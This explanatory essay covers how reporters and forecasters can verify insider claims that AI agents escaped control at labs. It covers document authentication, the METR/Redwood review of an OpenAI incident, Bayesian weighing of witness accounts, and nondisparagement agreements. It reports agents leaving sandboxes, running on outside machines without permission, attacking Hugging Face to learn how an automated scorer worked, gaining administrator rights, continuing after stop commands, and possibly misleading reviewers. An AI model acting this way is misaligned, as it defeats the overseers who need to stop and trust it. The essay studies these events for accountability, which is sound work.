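Officials can compel a lab to produce records that reporters can only request. Alabama and California subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve internal documents. California's complaint states that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The total also doesn't show how many times staff tried and failed to stop an agent. California pleads its facts "on information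 and belief", which means it believes them but does not claim to know them first-hand.

### Authenticating a document without exposing the witness

The details that make a document convincing can also identify the person who supplied it. OpenAI's search for leakers extended beyond its own systems to researchers' personal phones. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security officers asked three researchers, whom the company later dismissed, to unlock their phones. The officers could see that some of the three had been messaging an outside researcher, even though those chats were set to delete automatically.

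Before looking at a document, a reporter should ask how many people can open it and whether the company logs who does. A witness is much harder to identify if 400 employees can read a ticket than if only five can. Reading the document in the witness's presence and taking notes is safer than keeping a copy, because a company can vary a word or the spacing in each reader's version and use the difference to trace a copy to the witness. Nobody should ask the witness to go back and fetch more, because an investigator would check the access logs for searches made weeks after the event. The witness also needs a lawyer before handing anything over.

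The next step is to test the details that a forger would be likely to get wrong. Every company has its own format for ticket numbers, machine names and on-call rotas, and a former employee can say whether a format looks right without being told about the incident. An apparent error may only reflect a difference in time zones. The transcripts in the Hugging Face review used UTC, the international reference time. Ten o'clock on a Tuesday night in San Francisco is already Wednesday in UTC, so a log dated Wednesday would fit an account of a Tuesday night.

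Many mail servers attach a digital signature to emails (the standard is called DKIM), and anyone with the original file can use it to check which domain signed the message and whether the signed parts have changed since. The test doesn't work on a screenshot, and mail that never left the company may have no signature. Because the original file usually contains the recipient's address, the reporter should run the test privately and publish only the result.

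A reporter who contacts the company should ask about the event, not the document. Asking "Did an agent run on machines outside your network on Tuesday night?" reveals less than citing a ticket number. Authenticating the document shows only that it came from the company. The witness may still have misread it, as most experts thought Blake Lemoine had.

### Reading the company's reply

A company may deny that the event happened at all, as Microsoft did over the India tests. That denial was false, but such denials are still some evidence against a whistleblower's account, because the company holds the records and will look worse if they come out and contradict the denial. The evidence is stronger when the company names the records it checked and who checked them.

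More often, a company disputes the wording of an account. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Both companies objected, but neither denied having sought some control. Anthropic said the report did not accurately characterise all of its discussions with evaluators, which leaves open that it was accurate about some. It also confirmed part of the story by saying that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators new to the company. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

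Some replies from a lab do not dispute the events themselves. KJZZ quotes an internal OpenAI memo saying the company does not dismiss employees for raising concerns, which disputes the motive for the dismissals but not that they happened. When California sued, a spokesman said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The statement does not deny the incidents, but that isn't an admission, since defendants have legal reasons to avoid detail.

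A refusal to comment is very weak evidence. Companies and other organizations often refuse out of habit, whether or not the story is true. METR declined to discuss OpenAI's dismissals with NPR, although one of the three people dismissed had been its technical contact. METR may have known nothing useful or wanted to protect its access to OpenAI.

Reporters get more out of a company by asking about one claim at a time, in terms that a log could have recorded, such as whether commands from the agent's account ran on outside machines, whether staff ordered the agent to stop, and when it stopped. If the company answers the other questions but not whether staff ordered a stop, that question is worth asking again. Reporters should keep dated copies of the answers, since companies revise them. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI updated its account of the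 break-in, and argues that a dated correction is healthy while a silent change would not be.

### What METR and Redwood could check

The review by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research is the best public benchmark for a full check. They worked on site at OpenAI for six days, in three two-day visits, and interviewed nine researchers in some depth.

OpenAI chose the period under review, a little over two weeks, and agreed to seven questions, which covered the models that took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The reviewers could describe their terms and say whether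 OpenAI had removed anything important. They said that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that they worried their report might discourage other companies from inviting reviewers, and that this worry had affected some of their editing decisions.

OpenAI gave the reviewers about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board, which came to more than 70,000 messages and files. They could not search the company's systems themselves and had to request each set of data.

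The first set of transcripts was badly incomplete. The reviewers discovered this by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages related to the attack on Hugging Face, and the reviewers could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the reviewers had about 30 percent of the relevant activity. On the third visit, it supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, chosen by a simple search that the reviewers could inspect. They ran the test again and traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the new set. If 5 percent of the messages had come from agents outside the set, the chance of a result that good would have been only about 4 percent. Anyone who receives a bundle of leaked files can do the same on a small scale by picking items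 from one record and looking for their counterparts in another.

The transcripts also had no times for individual actions. The reviewers reconstructed them from moments when an agent had happened to check the clock, and tested the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

With this material, the reviewers could count the agents themselves instead of relying on OpenAI's account. They found that roughly 1,200 used the message board and 700 joined the attack. They also differed from OpenAI in emphasis. OpenAI's summary called agents looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident, while the reviewers concluded that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked, which OpenAI's summary also mentions. The review and OpenAI's own report are not independent sources, however, because OpenAI supplied the data and vouched that the transcripts were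 unredacted, and its report drew partly on the review.

The reviewers could not rule out that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it, because agents had gained administrator rights by then. There was too much text for the reviewers to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and the reviewers could not rule out that the model had misled them. The review did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or planned fixes, the earlier incidents in training, or the later compromise of OpenAI's internal systems.

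For anyone using the working definition of loss of control, the biggest gap is in the choice of questions. None of the seven covered when staff first noticed the agents, or whether anyone tried to stop them and failed. The three skilled reviewers had over a thousand transcripts, but they did not set out to settle the most important claim in the invented engineer's story, which an on-call employee might settle in one conversation.

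### The case for access and the case against

Outsiders cannot verify much without access. METR has argued that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, and METR had six days. One reader, commenting on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, asked for powers like those of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and for laws to impose them if companies would not agree.

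The companies reply that open access would expose secrets and weaken security. Reuters' sources say they fear embedded evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. In Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI makes a similar argument against disclosing training data, saying its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Evaluators are also targets for attackers, who stole one of METR's access keys in March, although METR (2026) believes they reached no sensitive information. The transcript of a model's successful escape would also partly show how to carry out another.

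These are good reasons not to publish the records, but weaker reasons to keep a vetted reviewer from reading them. OpenAI let three outsiders read 1,300 raw transcripts, and the reviewers said the redactions did not undermine their main conclusions. Architecture is a harder case, and Anthropic excluded it from the "employee-like access" it has promised METR, according to The Wall Street Journal. But a reviewer does not need the architecture to establish whether an agent ran on an outside machine for nine hours.

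Newer arrangements allow more time but still restrict testimony. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that promised access to source code, monitoring systems and staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo may speak to. Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to attest. An employee who told Apollo about an escape would still need a record to back up the account.

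Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having their own staff observe embedded evaluators at work. That might stop leaks, but a company observer would then be present when an employee had something awkward to tell the evaluators.

### The engineer's case

An infrastructure engineer's job would normally give access to the logs described. Three records would settle most of the story.

1. The access log of the outside machines, held by whoever owns them, would show whether the agent ran there for nine hours. The owner's name would also test the innocent explanation that the machines belonged to a contractor.
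2. The agent's transcript, from its first instruction, would help show whether the task allowed it to use those machines.
3. The incident ticket, with any stop commands attached, would show when staff noticed and what happened when they acted.

Suppose the log shows the agent outside its sandbox from 22:30 to 07:30, and the transcript contains no permission to leave. If staff opened an incident ticket at 23:40 and sent a stop command at 23:52, but the agent kept running until morning, the event meets the working definition of loss of control. If they opened the ticket at 07:15 and stopped the agent within minutes, it was an escape that nobody noticed for most of the night. If the ticket records a decision at midnight to let the agent run, staff may have misjudged the danger, but they did not try and fail to stop it.

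An outsider is unlikely to see any of the lab's internal records. The owner of the machines might confirm a time but nothing else, and an outsider probably can't check the incident ticket unless a second insider has seen it or a regulator demands it. The on-call rota is a better lead because it names the few people who would know first-hand whether the stop command worked.

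## Working out how far to believe an account

Outsiders have to decide how far to believe the engineer without seeing the lab's records. A probability is easier to question and revise than an impression, and they can base a first estimate on other fields' records of how often insiders turn out to be right.

### How often insiders are right in other fields

The best-known research on whistleblowers is about corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004. They kept those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets, then removed suits that courts dismissed, suits that settled for under $3 million and some other weak or unsuitable cases, leaving 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. They read about 800 news articles on each to find out who first brought it to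 light. The person the press called the whistleblower was not always the first to expose the fraud. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal, not the employee Sherron Watkins.

In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own managers or board revealed the problem. Employees exposed 26 of the other 152 (17 percent), more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 22.

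That 17 percent is the share of exposed frauds that employees brought to light. We can't work out from this study what share of employees' allegations were true, because the researchers began with frauds that had already come out and had no list of employees whose accusations came to nothing. The study is better evidence that staff know things professional watchdogs miss, because employees come across the evidence in the course of their work, while an outsider has to look for it.

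Company hotline records are useful to a forecaster because they start with the accusation. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports made through internal systems at more than 1,000 listed US companies. The data included how managers reviewed each report and what they decided. In a summary of the research, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), they argue that a company with more reports does not necessarily have more problems, and may just be better at hearing about them. An AI lab with many internal complaints could therefore be safer than one with few.

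NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) is the most recent large source on how often investigators substantiate reports, meaning that they find the allegations at least partly correct. NAVEX sells hotline systems, and its figures cover 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organisations in 2025. The median organisation substantiated 44 percent of allegations. The median was 50 percent for named reports and 34 percent for anonymous ones. A tenth of organisations substantiated 8 percent or less, and another tenth substantiated 83 percent or more.

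The subject of a report matters at least as much as whether it is signed. Across all the organisations, investigators substantiated 74 percent of reports about misused assets and 64 percent of those about health and safety, but only 32 percent of those about discrimination and 16 percent of those about retaliation. A missing laptop leaves a record, but a manager's reason for denying a promotion may not. Similarly, a claim that an agent was on an outside machine should be easier to check against records than a claim that managers buried the incident.

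These rates could mislead for three reasons. Companies investigate complaints about themselves, which may be part of why they uphold so few about retaliation. NAVEX also leaves out reports that investigators closed for lack of information, so the confirmed share of all reports is lower. Finally, most of the reports are about everyday workplace matters. Investigators at a hospital or a shop know what theft looks like, but they have no such experience with an escaped agent.

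Hotline data also contradict the usual advice to discount hearsay. *Not just hearsay and rumor*, a study of more than two million reports by Stubben, Burris and colleagues, found that managers were more likely to believe and act on second-hand accounts than first-hand ones. The researchers wrote in CFO, a publication for finance executives, that second-hand reports were almost 50 percent more likely to be substantiated. One possible explanation is that people who report first-hand are often complaining about how somebody treated them, which is hard to prove, while people who pass on a colleague's story have already decided that it is worth reporting. A manager can also question the colleague, which someone reading the story in a newspaper can't do.

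The closest comparison to an AI lab may be a nuclear plant, where technical staff also work with a dangerous technology that few outsiders can inspect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission received 261 allegations about the industry in 2024, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. The commission splits each allegation into concerns, usually one to three. Over the five years to 2024, it substantiated an average of about 22 percent of concerns about reactors and 47 percent of those about companies that handle nuclear materials. In 2024 the reactor figure was 18 percent.

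Assessing allegations separately makes a difference, because investigators may confirm some and not others. Workers and others at the Saint Lucie nuclear plant in Florida made 20 allegations in 2024, up from four the year before. NRC inspectors interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and confirmed that senior managers had made most operators unwilling to raise safety concerns with their superiors. The agency also looked into six concerns about discrimination at the plant and substantiated none.

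The NRC's rates include concerns from members of the public, the agency's own inspectors and companies reporting on themselves, so they are an imperfect measure of plant workers' reliability. An unsubstantiated concern may also be true. For example, one anonymous complaint about the Quad Cities plant in Illinois was too vague for the agency to evaluate. NRC inspectors can also enter a plant, read the records and compare them with detailed written rules, which nobody can routinely do at an AI lab. Without those powers, they would confirm fewer complaints, even if the workers were just as truthful.

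### Curveball

A false account can also get past people whose job is to catch one. An Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball sought asylum in Germany and falsely told German intelligence officers that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. After the 2003 invasion, President George W. Bush appointed a commission to find out why US intelligence on Iraq's weapons had been so wrong. Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb chaired the commission, which reported in March 2005.

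The commission found that US defence intelligence officers circulated almost 100 reports from Curveball between January 2000 and September 2001. The official intelligence estimate of October 2002 included the mobile plants, and Secretary of State Colin Powell described them to the UN Security Council in February 2003. Nearly all the intelligence about the plants came from Curveball, who had made it up.

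Curveball looked like a good witness. He said he had worked on the project, and he understood the engineering and gave a lot of technical detail. Analysts took the detail as a sign that he was telling the truth, but he was a chemical engineer and also had the training to invent it. The American officers who passed on his reports did not check his background, because they thought that was the job of the German service handling him, which would not let the Americans question him freely. Only one US official met him before the war, and came away with doubts. CIA investigators later learned that he had lost his job in 1995, about when he said his secret work began.

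Powell's speech also relied on other sources, which made the claim look corroborated. One was a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled a fabricator in May 2002, but the people who prepared the speech never received the warning.

Curveball is only one case, so it can't give an error rate. The engineer's background is also easier to check than Curveball's was, because a reporter can usually confirm within a day or two that someone works at an AI company and does the job they claim to do. But an AI insider could share Curveball's other apparent strengths, such as fluency and technical detail, and still be wrong.

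### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising the probability of a claim when new evidence comes in. It has two inputs. The prior is the claim's probability before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that is equally probable in both cases has a ratio of 1 and leaves the probability unchanged.

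The arithmetic is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 5 percent means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

You can turn odds back into a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the two. Odds of 1 to 19 become 1/20, or 5 percent.

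The substantiation rates above are probabilities that a claim is true once somebody has made it, so they are neither priors nor likelihood ratios. A forecaster who starts with NAVEX's 44 percent and then multiplies the odds because an engineer has come forward counts the engineer's report twice. To get a likelihood ratio from the NRC's figures, a researcher would also need to know how often plants had the same faults when nobody complained, and nobody has that number. The ratios below are therefore assumptions, although the hotline data give some idea of whether they are reasonable.

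### The engineer's account as a calculation

A reader has to state the claim before giving it a probability. Here, the claim is that at some time in the past three months, an agent at the engineer's company ran for hours on outside machines without permission. That claim covers the escape but not whether staff tried to stop it.

Suppose the prior is 5 percent. A rough count gives a similar figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that models had escaped their test environments. If ten companies count as frontier developers, three had at least one such event in the year, which implies a chance of 8 or 9 percent per company in any three months. Not every escape lasts for hours, so 5 percent is plausible for a typical company. It would be much too low for OpenAI if California is right that the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing.

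Now an anonymous source tells a reporter that a colleague saw an agent escape. Stories like this are more likely to surface after a real escape, but people at AI companies talk about escapes constantly, and a misunderstood remark could start a false story. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds from 1:19 to 3:19, which is a probability of 3/22, or about 14 percent.

Suppose the engineer instead speaks to the reporter by name, after reading the logs. Of 1,000 hypothetical companies in the same position, 50 had an escape and 950 did not. An engineer comes forward with an account like this at 20 percent of the companies that had an escape and at 2 percent of the others, so such an account is 10 times as likely after an escape. That makes 10 true accounts and 19 false ones, so the probability that this one is true is 10/29, or 34 percent.

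The account is probably false, even though the engineer is ten times more likely to give it if it is true. The figure is lower than many people would expect because a false account could arise at many more companies than a true one could.

If the rumour began with the engineer, the engineer's ratio replaces the rumour's, because multiplying by 3 and then by 10 would count the same observation twice.

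The increase from 3 to 10 reflects that the witness is named and saw the logs. NAVEX's data support only part of it. The 50 percent rate for named reports is odds of 1 to 1, and the 34 percent rate for anonymous ones is odds of about 1 to 2, so the odds for named reports were roughly twice as high. But the data compare different complaints, so they can't show for certain what would happen if the same person signed the same complaint. The research on second-hand reports doesn't support the rest of the increase and may count against it. Someone who took the hotline data at face value might use 6 instead of 10, which would give 24 percent. The argument for a larger increase is that an outsider can question the engineer about the logs but can't question an unnamed colleague of an unnamed source.

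A flat denial from the company also changes the odds. Suppose companies issue one 90 percent of the time when a story is false and 30 percent of the time when it is true. A denial is then three times as likely if the story is false, so it divides the odds by 3, and the probability that the engineer's account is true falls from 34 percent to 15 percent. Microsoft's false denial about the India tests is a reason not to divide by much more than 3. A refusal to comment is about equally likely whether the story is true or false, so it can be ignored.

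All of this concerns only whether the agent escaped. The working definition of loss of control also requires that staff tried and failed to stop it. Suppose the forecaster concludes from the evidence that there is an 81 percent chance the agent escaped and, if it did, a 30 percent chance that staff tried and failed to stop it. The probability that the event meets the definition is then 0.81 × 0.30, or about 24 percent.

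### When two witnesses are really one

A second witness is the easiest way to reach 81 percent. Suppose a colleague from another team, who has not spoken to the engineer, says the outside machines' network traffic appeared on their own monitoring screen that night. This testimony might have a ratio of 8, a little below the engineer's 10 because even people who have never met can make the same mistake, for example if a shared inventory wrongly lists a contractor's machines as a stranger's. The odds would rise from 10:19 to 80:19, and the probability from 34 to 81 percent.

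If the colleague only heard about the escape from the engineer, the second account is much weaker evidence. It still counts for something, because the colleague knows the engineer and might have refused to repeat a story that sounded wrong. With a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds become 20 to 19, or 51 percent, which is 30 points lower than if the colleague had learned of the escape independently.

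Often the reader can't tell whether a second account is independent. Suppose an independent colleague would speak up 40 percent of the time if the story is true and 5 percent if it is false, a ratio of 8. A colleague who had only heard the engineer's version would repeat it 60 percent of the time if it is true and 30 percent if it is false, a ratio of 2, since repeating gossip takes little effort. If both kinds of colleague are equally likely, a second account appears 50 percent of the time when the story is true and 17.5 percent when it is false. The combined ratio is about 2.9, and the probability that the story is true is 60 percent. The ratio is below the 5 you would get by averaging 8 and 2 because most second accounts of a false story come from people repeating it.

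The same mistake gets worse with more witnesses. Axios drew on more than two dozen sources for its November report about unreleased models. If each of 24 sources had a ratio of only 2 and all were independent, their combined ratio would be almost 17 million, enough to make practically anything certain. They probably weren't independent, so it makes more sense to estimate how many separate observations they had between them. If 20 people heard about one test in the same meeting, their accounts are good evidence that the meeting took place, but they amount to little more than one source for what happened in the test.

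There is also a limit to how much further statements from the same person can add. Suppose that in 5 percent of the cases where there was no escape, a witness would invent the whole story and supply whatever details anyone asked for. The combined likelihood ratio of everything the witness says then can't go above 20, because the story would appear at least 5 percent of the time even if it were false. If the prior probability of an escape is 5 percent, the witness's statements can raise it to 51 percent at most. Curveball's hundred or so reports had the same weakness. Only a detail that someone else can check, such as a machine address that its owner recognises, can raise the probability beyond that limit.

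To judge whether a second witness is independent, it helps to ask "How did you first hear about this?" and "Had you talked to anyone about it before you looked at the records?" A witness whose account is slightly inconsistent with the engineer's may be more useful than one who repeats the engineer's phrases, because people who saw an event from different places rarely describe it in the same words.

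### Motives, mistakes and what gets heard

A witness's motives matter only insofar as they affect how likely the account is to be false. Exposing a company is risky. In the cases Dyck and colleagues studied, 82 percent of the employees who gave their names said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Someone with nothing to gain is unlikely to take that risk to tell a lie. This is a good reason to believe such a witness is sincere, though a sincere witness can still be wrong.

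Financial rewards bring more people forward, but it is less clear whether they bring more false claims. A US law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Three whistleblower suits in the sample brought payments of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. In healthcare, where the government is a large customer, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds that outsiders or staff brought to light, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The healthcare figure comes from only 17 cases.

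To test whether rewards attracted false claims, the researchers compared the share of frivolous lawsuits in healthcare with the share elsewhere. By their counts, 13 of 30 healthcare suits were frivolous, or 43 percent (the draft prints 36.7 percent), compared with 272 of 471 elsewhere, or 58 percent. With only 30 healthcare suits, the difference could be chance. The test is also indirect, because the suits were brought by shareholders, who don't receive the rewards.

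A bad motive doesn't make information false. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried to bet against its shares and sought payment for what he knew from a short seller, a lawyer, a newspaper and the government. He got little more than a small consulting contract, but "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" credits him with exposing one of its 216 cases. An AI engineer might want a job at a rival, an advantage in a dispute over dismissal or stricter regulation of the industry. The wish for regulation is the easiest motive to overlook because it looks public-spirited, but political aims can also lead people to lie. Curveball, the Iraqi informant who made false claims about biological weapons, told The Guardian in 2011 that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

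For an engineer reading logs, honest mistakes are probably a bigger danger than lies. Suppose the 2 percent chance that an engineer reports an escape at a company that hasn't had one is made up of 0.5 percentage points for lies and 1.5 for mistakes. If a reporter could rule out lies, the ratio would rise from 10 to about 13, and the probability of an escape from 34 to 41 percent. Ruling out mistakes instead would raise the ratio to 40 and the probability to 68 percent. On these figures, an hour finding out who owns the outside machines is more useful than an hour investigating the engineer's grudges, though the opposite would be true for a reporter who thinks lies are more common than mistakes.

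The way a story reaches the public also affects its likelihood ratio. The public hears from whichever employee, out of thousands, has the most alarming thing to say, rather than from one chosen at random. Suppose each employee has a 1 in 30,000 chance of telling a false escape story in a given period. The chance that at least one of them does so is 2 percent at a company with 600 staff and 18 percent at a company with 6,000.

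A real escape at the larger company would not produce ten times as many true accounts, because about the same number of people would be on call. If the chance of a true account is still 20 percent, the chance of hearing any escape story, true or false, is about 34 percent after a real escape and 18 percent without one. The ratio of those two chances drops to about 1.9, and the engineer's 34 percent falls to 9 percent.

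This is too pessimistic if the witness was one of the few people who could have seen the event. At a company of 6,000, perhaps 30 people could have read those logs that week, and the chance that one of them would tell a false story is far smaller than the chance that someone in the whole company would. Confirming that the engineer had access therefore restores much of the lost likelihood ratio. Editors' checks do the same if editors are no more lenient with dramatic stories than with dull ones.

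### Which number matters most

The table starts from the 81 percent result, which assumes a 5 percent prior, a likelihood ratio of 10 for the engineer and a likelihood ratio of 8 for an independent second witness. Each row changes only one of these three numbers.

| Input | Low value | Value used | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 percent gives 45 percent | 5 percent gives 81 percent | 20 percent gives 95 percent |
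| Engineer's ratio | 3 gives 56 percent | 10 gives 81 percent | 20 gives 89 percent |
| Second witness's ratio | 2 gives 51 percent | 8 gives 81 percent | 12 gives 86 percent |

Changing the prior moves the answer most, by 50 percentage points. Reasonable people also disagree more about the prior than about the witnesses. Raising it from 1 to 20 percent multiplies the odds by about 25, while each witness's likelihood ratio varies by a factor of six or seven. Two forecasters who seem to be arguing about the engineer's honesty may actually disagree about how often agents escape. It helps to publish the prior and the ratios separately, so that a reader with a different prior can redo the calculation.

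This method can justify almost any answer, since the probability is 6 percent with all three low values and 98 percent with all three high values. Anyone who quotes a single figure, such as 81 percent, should therefore state the assumptions behind it. But a person who simply "finds the engineer credible" makes the same three assumptions without stating them, so nobody can tell which one to challenge.

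An independent record narrows the range much faster than further argument about the witnesses. Suppose the owner of the outside machines, who has no connection to the engineer, confirms from its own logs that the company's agent ran there overnight without permission. If that confirmation is 100 times more likely if the escape happened than if it didn't, even someone who began at 1 percent and has heard only the engineer should be at 91 percent. So a reporter with one day left before a deadline should call the owner before looking for a third colleague.

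## Nondisparagement agreements, the right to warn letter and dismissals

The engineer's colleagues could confirm or refute the story, but none of them has spoken. Perhaps they saw nothing unusual. They may also be staying silent because they signed a nondisparagement agreement, could lose their shares, or watched the company dismiss someone for talking to outsiders.

Press reports often confuse nondisclosure agreements with nondisparagement agreements. A nondisclosure agreement, which technology companies routinely ask staff to sign, forbids a person to reveal the company's confidential information. An engineer who describes an agent's logs to a reporter breaks it, even without criticising anybody. A nondisparagement agreement forbids a person to criticise the company, even if the criticism is true or based on public information. A former employee who says only that they stopped trusting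 the managers breaks this kind of agreement, although they have given away no secret.

### OpenAI's exit papers

Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees a release to sign that contained nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, saw the papers and reported on 17 May that people who signed promised not to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives and could not admit that they had made the promise.

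Those who refused stood to lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay. OpenAI's termination letters told departing employees to sign within 60 days if they wanted to keep it. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, leaving little time to find a lawyer. OpenAI could also apply pressure less openly, by deciding who took part in share sales. Its equity did not trade on a stock exchange, so staff could usually sell only when the company arranged a sale to investors.

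Daniel Kokotajlo, whose claim about GPT-4 in India Microsoft eventually confirmed, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign a nondisparagement agreement. Refusing put nearly $2 million in equity at risk, which he estimated was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported him saying that he had given up the equity so that he could criticise the company in future. It listed him among eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left. Outsiders could not tell whether those who said less after leaving were content or had signed.

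OpenAI backed down within a week. On 18 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. On 22 May Piper published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity, some of which bore Altman's signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely, so the signature does not prove that he knew. The next day OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from their nondisparagement promises, unless the promise was mutual. In June it said that former staff could join share sales on the same terms as current staff.

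Because OpenAI gave up the threat, Kokotajlo's refusal probably cost him less than he expected. He could not have known that when he refused.

OpenAI's retreat on nondisparagement agreements did not change its nondisclosure agreements. Someone who had watched an agent escape could now call OpenAI reckless in public, but could not safely describe the logs. The nondisclosure agreements had always been the bigger obstacle to testimony about a loss of control.

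### The SEC complaint and Anthropic's contracts

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that unnamed whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that staff had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and had to waive the rewards the SEC pays to people whose information leads to a successful case.

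An SEC rule forbids anyone, including private companies, to impede a person from contacting the commission about a possible breach of securities law. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing employees waive whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied to the complaint that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures (reports that the law forbids an employer to punish) and that it had already removed the nondisparagement terms. The complaint is only an allegation about the wording of contracts, but the SEC can demand to see them.

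Even a successful complaint would have done little for someone who had seen an agent escape, because an escape doesn't in itself break securities law, though misleading investors about one might.

That summer, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators asked whether OpenAI itself had the strict non-retaliation policies and whistleblower channels it required of its suppliers. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan also asked Altman about the company's whistleblower protections, citing a "discrepancy" between his public comments and reports of what OpenAI had done.

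Anthropic also used nondisparagement terms. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity and had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say they had, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

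That promise is narrower than OpenAI's release, because it covers concerns about safety but not, for example, complaints about how Anthropic treats its staff. It is still useful to a reporter, because a former Anthropic employee who won't discuss an incident can at least say whether they signed a nondisparagement agreement.

### The right to warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name. Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, still at Google DeepMind, was the only current employee among the seven. The four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously.

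The signatories argued that AI carries serious risks, including loss of control of autonomous systems, which they said could end in human extinction. AI companies know more than outsiders do about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work. They have only weak obligations to share this information with governments, none to share it with the public, and financial reasons to avoid oversight. Employees are therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking to anyone except the companies.

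The headline of TIME's report, Burga (2024), *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*, goes further than the letter. The signatories wrote that companies hold important information and need not share it, but they did not describe a particular danger that either company had hidden.

The letter's signers argued that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated". Suppose that in June 2024 an agent had used a company account to rent outside machines and had run on them for nine hours without harming anyone. Quite possibly nobody would have broken a law. In that case, an engineer who reported the escape could not have relied on a statute that protects people who report crimes, however dangerous the escape was.

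The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. to make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity;
2. to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation;
3. to support open criticism, including in public, as long as people protect trade secrets;
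4. not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It pointed to its anonymous hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee. VentureBeat noted that the committee included many current board members, so it was a poor alternative for an employee with a complaint about the board. Google declined to comment.

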